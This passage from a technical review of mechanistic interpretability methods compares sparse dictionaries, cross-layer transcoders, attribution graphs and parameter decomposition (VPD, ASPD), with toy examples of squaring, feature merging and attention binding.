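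Superposition also complicates the connection weights, because many atoms can overlap slightly with an encoder direction, and each then gets a nonzero weight whether or not the network uses the connection. In a 2025 report that they labelled low-confidence, Olah and others reproduced this interference in toy models. They also found that, for one feature in a small language model, weights from real connections and from interference were similar in size, so a researcher could not separate them just by discarding small weights.

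Transcoders are still sparse dictionaries, so much of the criticism of SAEs applies to them. Each latent has one direction at the layer's input and one at its output, and the sparsity penalty is still lower when a few specific latents replace several general ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. Nearly all the latents were in use at both sizes, and a check of their directions indicated that the larger dictionaries had split the smaller ones' latents rather than found new ones. Bushnaq and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the result matches what other researchers have found in SAEs.

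### Dictionaries that span several layers

Information that an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so separate dictionaries for each layer may learn the same direction many times. Crosscoders avoid this by giving each latent an atom at every layer they cover. In 2024 Lindsey and others trained one on an 18-layer model, and it reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. For large dictionaries, though, it needed about twice as much computing power as the SAEs to reach a given loss. Gurnee and colleagues later used a crosscoder to find the latents that count characters in a line. But a standard crosscoder still reconstructs activations, so it also represents information that persists through many layers without being useful to any of them.

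A cross-layer transcoder reconstructs the outputs of MLP layers instead. Its latents read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{m}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z_k$$

Here $\hat{m}_\ell$ is the imitation of MLP layer $\ell$, $z_k$ is the list of latents that read at layer $k$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}$ contains their atoms for layer $\ell$. The formula omits the constant terms. Ameisen and others gave an example in which latents from the first layer replaced a chain of seven steps. This makes an explanation much shorter. But if the model itself renews the information at each step, the shorter explanation omits part of the mechanism.

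### Building an attribution graph

In 2025 Ameisen, Lindsey and others at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at one prediction for one prompt. They build a graph in four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the scaling factors in its normalization steps and the activity of every latent.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder. At each layer and token position, add an *error node*, a fixed vector that makes up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one.
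3. Hold the attention patterns and scaling factors at their recorded values. Each latent's reading is then a sum of contributions from the tokens, the earlier latents and the error nodes.
4. Draw an edge for each contribution, work backwards from the predicted token, and remove the nodes and edges that matter least.

The best-known example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas contribute to latents for Texas. The Texas latents and latents that promote naming a capital together raise the score for "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with latents for California, the completion changed to "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct edge from Dallas to latents that promote "Austin", so the model seems to combine a two-step inference with a simple association.

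The California test is strong evidence for the intermediate step because it changed the original model's answer in a predictable way. But the researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs covered only a small part of the mechanism.

### What the graphs leave out

The error nodes make the replacement model's output exactly match the original's on the chosen prompt. They would do this however bad the transcoder was, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. The graph explains less when more of the prediction passes through the error nodes, which nobody has interpreted.

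That share can be large. In work that Shi and colleagues review, Marks and others built circuits from SAE latents for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. About 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half of it. But the circuits the researchers interpreted were smaller and accounted for only 21%, and removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The latents' advantage over neurons also looks smaller now, since Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for an agreement circuit in Llama 3.1 8B.

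Because attribution graphs freeze the attention patterns, they can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but they also leave out why an attention head attended to "Dallas". Kamath and others have since extended the graphs to attention, but Bushnaq and colleagues note that this extension does not identify calculations spread over several heads.

The transcoder may also compute the model's output in a different way than the model does. It is much wider than the layers it imitates, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out that it can perform computations that the original layers could not. Interventions on the original model, like the one with California, help catch such errors, but only in the parts of the graph that researchers test.

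### Latents near the cut-off

Attribution graphs can also mispredict how the dictionary's own latents respond to an intervention. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines graphs that connect TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers. Suppose such an SAE keeps the two latents with the highest readings and sets the rest to zero, and the top three readings are 5, 2.0 and 1.9. An intervention at the previous layer lowers the second reading to 1.8 and raises the third to 1.95. The second latent then drops from 2.0 to zero, and the third jumps from zero to 1.95. A standard graph includes only the latents that were active before the intervention, so it predicts only a fall from 2.0 to 1.8.

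In five pairs of public SAEs for small Pythia models, ablating one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. Li proposed a "margin graph", which applies the predicted changes to all the readings and then selects the top $k$ again. On one pair for Pythia-70M, this reduced the typical error in the predicted activities from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change gives an error of 1. However, rerunning the affected part of the model was faster on a graphics processor.

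The margin graph predicted the latents' activities better than the standard graph did, but it predicted the model's behaviour worse. When Li inserted the predicted activities into the model on an agreement task, the average error in the predicted effect was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard one. Predicting no effect gave an error of 0.237. When latents switch on and off, the SAE's reconstruction changes more than the real activation does, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. So in this test, much of what the margin graph predicted correctly was the behaviour of the SAE's selection rule, not the model's. The problem was far smaller in a pair of ReLU SAEs, where a latent fades to zero gradually. Li tested behaviour on only one task and one pair, and none of the graphs used cross-layer transcoders.

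### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition writes the network's own weights as a sum of components, without using a replacement model, and looks for components such that any one input needs only a few. In the toy network with five features in two dimensions, the matrix that compresses the features has five columns, one for each feature. It is the sum of five matrices that each keep one column and set the others to zero. If only feature A is active, the other four matrices output zero, so removing them changes nothing. The decomposition can handle superposition because it has more components than the space has dimensions.

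Braun and others introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025. The method splits a network's weights into components that are trained to sum to the original weights (faithfulness), so that as few as possible are needed on each input (minimality), and to have low rank, which limits how many independent directions each can use (simplicity). Shi and colleagues report that it recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, including some with features in superposition and some with mechanisms spread over several layers. It required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published stochastic parameter decomposition, which uses rank-one components and tests them by weakening them at random. It needed less compute and was more stable, but its main tests were also on toy models. Other researchers used it to find a known copying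 mechanism in a toy transformer and applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small.

The 2026 version of Bushnaq and colleagues, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), was the first to treat a complete language model. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, or subcomponents:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{T} + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent measures how far its input extends along $V_c$ and writes the result along $U_c$. The matrix $\Delta$ contains whatever the subcomponents miss, and training keeps it small. For every token, a separate network gives each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$, which can take any value from $g_c$ to 1, and compares the model's output with the original. A subcomponent with importance 1 has to stay on, but the output should stay the same whether a subcomponent with importance 0 is on, off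 or anything in between.

This is a much stricter test than removing all the unimportant pieces together. Suppose a decomposition were just a lookup table, with a separate component that produces the right output for each training example. It would have no connection to the model's mechanisms, but it would pass the weaker test, which turns off the components for all other examples. It fails the stricter test because some of those components stay on and interfere with the output. VPD chooses some masks at random and others by searching for the combination that does the most damage.

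Two more losses keep the description short. One penalizes the sum of the importances, so that each token needs few subcomponents. The other penalizes subcomponents that are important on many tokens, which discourages merging unrelated mechanisms into one subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a principled measure of how simple a component is, and that these penalties may not be the best choice.

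### A complete small model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were in use, and a typical token needed 205. Varying the allowed number by a factor of eight hardly changed the number in use. This stability is the method's clearest advantage over sparse dictionaries, whose features keep splitting as the dictionaries grow.

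The decomposition is less accurate than those figures might suggest. The model's prediction error was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 with random masks and to 2.99 with the importances themselves as masks, a level the original model had reached after 9% of its training. Masks found by searching for damaging combinations were worse still. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320, so masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents changes the output drastically. Complete resistance to such a search may be unrealistic, because a thorough enough search can always exploit tiny effects, but nobody knows how much resistance a decomposition should have.

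VPD predicted text better than transcoders with the same number of active parts when each method used its usual training target, but this advantage disappeared when both used the same target. Its subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

A traced example shows why the masks matter. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the fewest subcomponents that could produce this answer with everything else switched off. Six were enough, and they formed two paths. One carried information about female gender forward from "princess", and the other marked "lost" as a verb that a pronoun might follow. With only these six active, the probability of "her" was 0.895, higher than in the full model.

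The six subcomponents are only part of the mechanism. When the researchers chose damaging masks for the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A graph built to withstand such masks had 150 subcomponents and gave "her" a probability of 0.443. The two paths are real parts of the calculation, but the model also has to suppress other answers, and the small circuit left that out. Researchers can mistake part of a mechanism for the whole whenever they test a circuit by switching off everything else in one particular way, as they have with many circuits made of neurons or SAE latents.

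Even the larger graph is an incomplete explanation. Like Anthropic's graphs, it shows how strongly one part influenced another on a single prompt, but it isn't enough on its own to calculate the output. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study how subcomponents combine inside the neurons' nonlinear functions.

### Larger models and a compromise

By late 2026, researchers had applied parameter decomposition to parts of much larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposes all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small, and single matrices in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen-3-8B. Its method, ASPD, trains an SAE-like dictionary on the residual stream and pairs each latent with one weight component, which is on only when the latent is active. The loss has one term for reconstructing the matrix's output and one for reconstructing the activations.

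On the Qwen matrix, a language model could pick out the odd example from a component's activating texts 57% of the time, compared with 22% for VPD's components and 20% by chance. Removing the components linked to a chosen latent also affected that latent much more selectively than removing random ones. But Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves, on one matrix at a time, while Bushnaq and colleagues had designed and tuned VPD for a whole model.

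ASPD scales partly because it drops two of VPD's requirements. Its components need not sum to the original weights, and the inactive ones need not be removable in every combination. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework, in which the same direction activates a component and is read by it. Whether a method counts as a sparse dictionary or a parameter decomposition therefore depends on which requirements it keeps. Because a sparse dictionary determines when each component is active, the earlier problems of merging and splitting can return.

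### Squaring, colour and shape, and binding

The earlier test cases show what each kind of information adds. The conclusions below follow from the methods' training objectives, and experiments on trained networks could contradict them.

| Method | Squaring a number | Colour and shape | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAE | Drops unused directions, but leaves the atom undetermined | Can still merge them | Does not explain attention |
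| Jacobian SAE | Bypasses the neurons inside the layer | Can still merge them | Does not explain attention |
| Crosscoder | Keeps unused directions | Can still merge them | Does not explain attention |
| Transcoder | Finds the output direction, but may calculate differently | Separates them if the layer uses only one | Takes attention as given |
| VPD | Solves the small version | Solves it in principle | Can represent the comparison, but untested |

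In the small version of the squaring case, three neurons have output weights (1, 2, 2). At $x = 3$ their activations are (3, 2, 1), so the output is 9. An end-to-end SAE could use a single latent and reconstruct the activations as (1, 2, 2), which drops the directions that don't affect the output and still gives 9. But (9, 0, 0) also gives 9, so the output does not determine the atom.

A transcoder only has to produce the 9. If it keeps one latent at a time, it can have three latents with readings $x$, $3x - 2$ and $5x - 6$, all with the same atom. The largest reading always equals the layer's output. At $x = 3$, for example, the readings are 3, 7 and 9. The transcoder matches the layer exactly, but it uses a different latent for each of three input ranges, while the network adds up the contributions of three neurons. Real transcoders seem to do something similar. Shi and colleagues cite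 an addition example in which each sum had its own latent, as in a lookup table, and the researchers proposed replacing these latents with a smaller set of linear transformations.

VPD gives the most natural answer here. The output weights form a rank-one matrix, so a single subcomponent that reads the direction (1, 2, 2) is enough. Splitting the matrix into one piece per neuron would only raise the number of important pieces when $x$ is large. The subcomponent shows what the next layer receives, but not why the sum of three bent lines approximates $x^2$.

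Suppose a layer copies colour and shape to new directions. A transcoder needs two active latents for a blue square if it keeps the variables separate and only one if it merges them, so its training objective favours merging, as an SAE's does. The penalty in a Jacobian SAE adds to this pressure, because separate latents on both sides of the layer have two connections on each input and merged latents have one. Merging would need far more connections over the whole dataset, but the penalty counts them one input at a time. A transcoder avoids the problem only if the layer ignores one of the variables. If the layer ignores shape, for example, a single "blue" latent covers every shape.

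Merged components fail in VPD because of the masks. A component for blue circles would also respond to a blue square, since half of its input is present. If it stayed on, it would add some "circle" to the output. Separate components for blue and circle don't interfere like this, so training should favor them. Whether it does in practice depends on how well the decomposition withstands the masks, which is VPD's weak point.

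Binding depends on attention. In the small transformer that retrieved facts about people, an attention head compared the query with each fact's entity and relation. A transcoder graph would show the answer moving from the right fact to the end of the prompt, but the comparison that selected this fact would be frozen. VPD does break it down. Leaving out the effect of token positions, the attention score is a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

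$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (V_c \cdot x_{\text{query}})\,(U_c \cdot U_{c'})\,(V_{c'} \cdot x_{\text{key}})$$

The query subcomponent $c$ reads the token that is attending, and the key subcomponent $c'$ reads a token it could attend to. Bushnaq and colleagues found one pair, spread over several heads, that makes tokens attend to those shortly before them. Removing the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced that attention. They also found a query subcomponent for forms of "to be" that interacts with a key subcomponent for "it".

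Matching people to cities would be harder, because a head that can compare a hundred names needs many rank-one pieces, and someone has to recognize that they perform one operation. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that are important at the same token, so their method can miss the link between a query at the end of a prompt and a key several words earlier.
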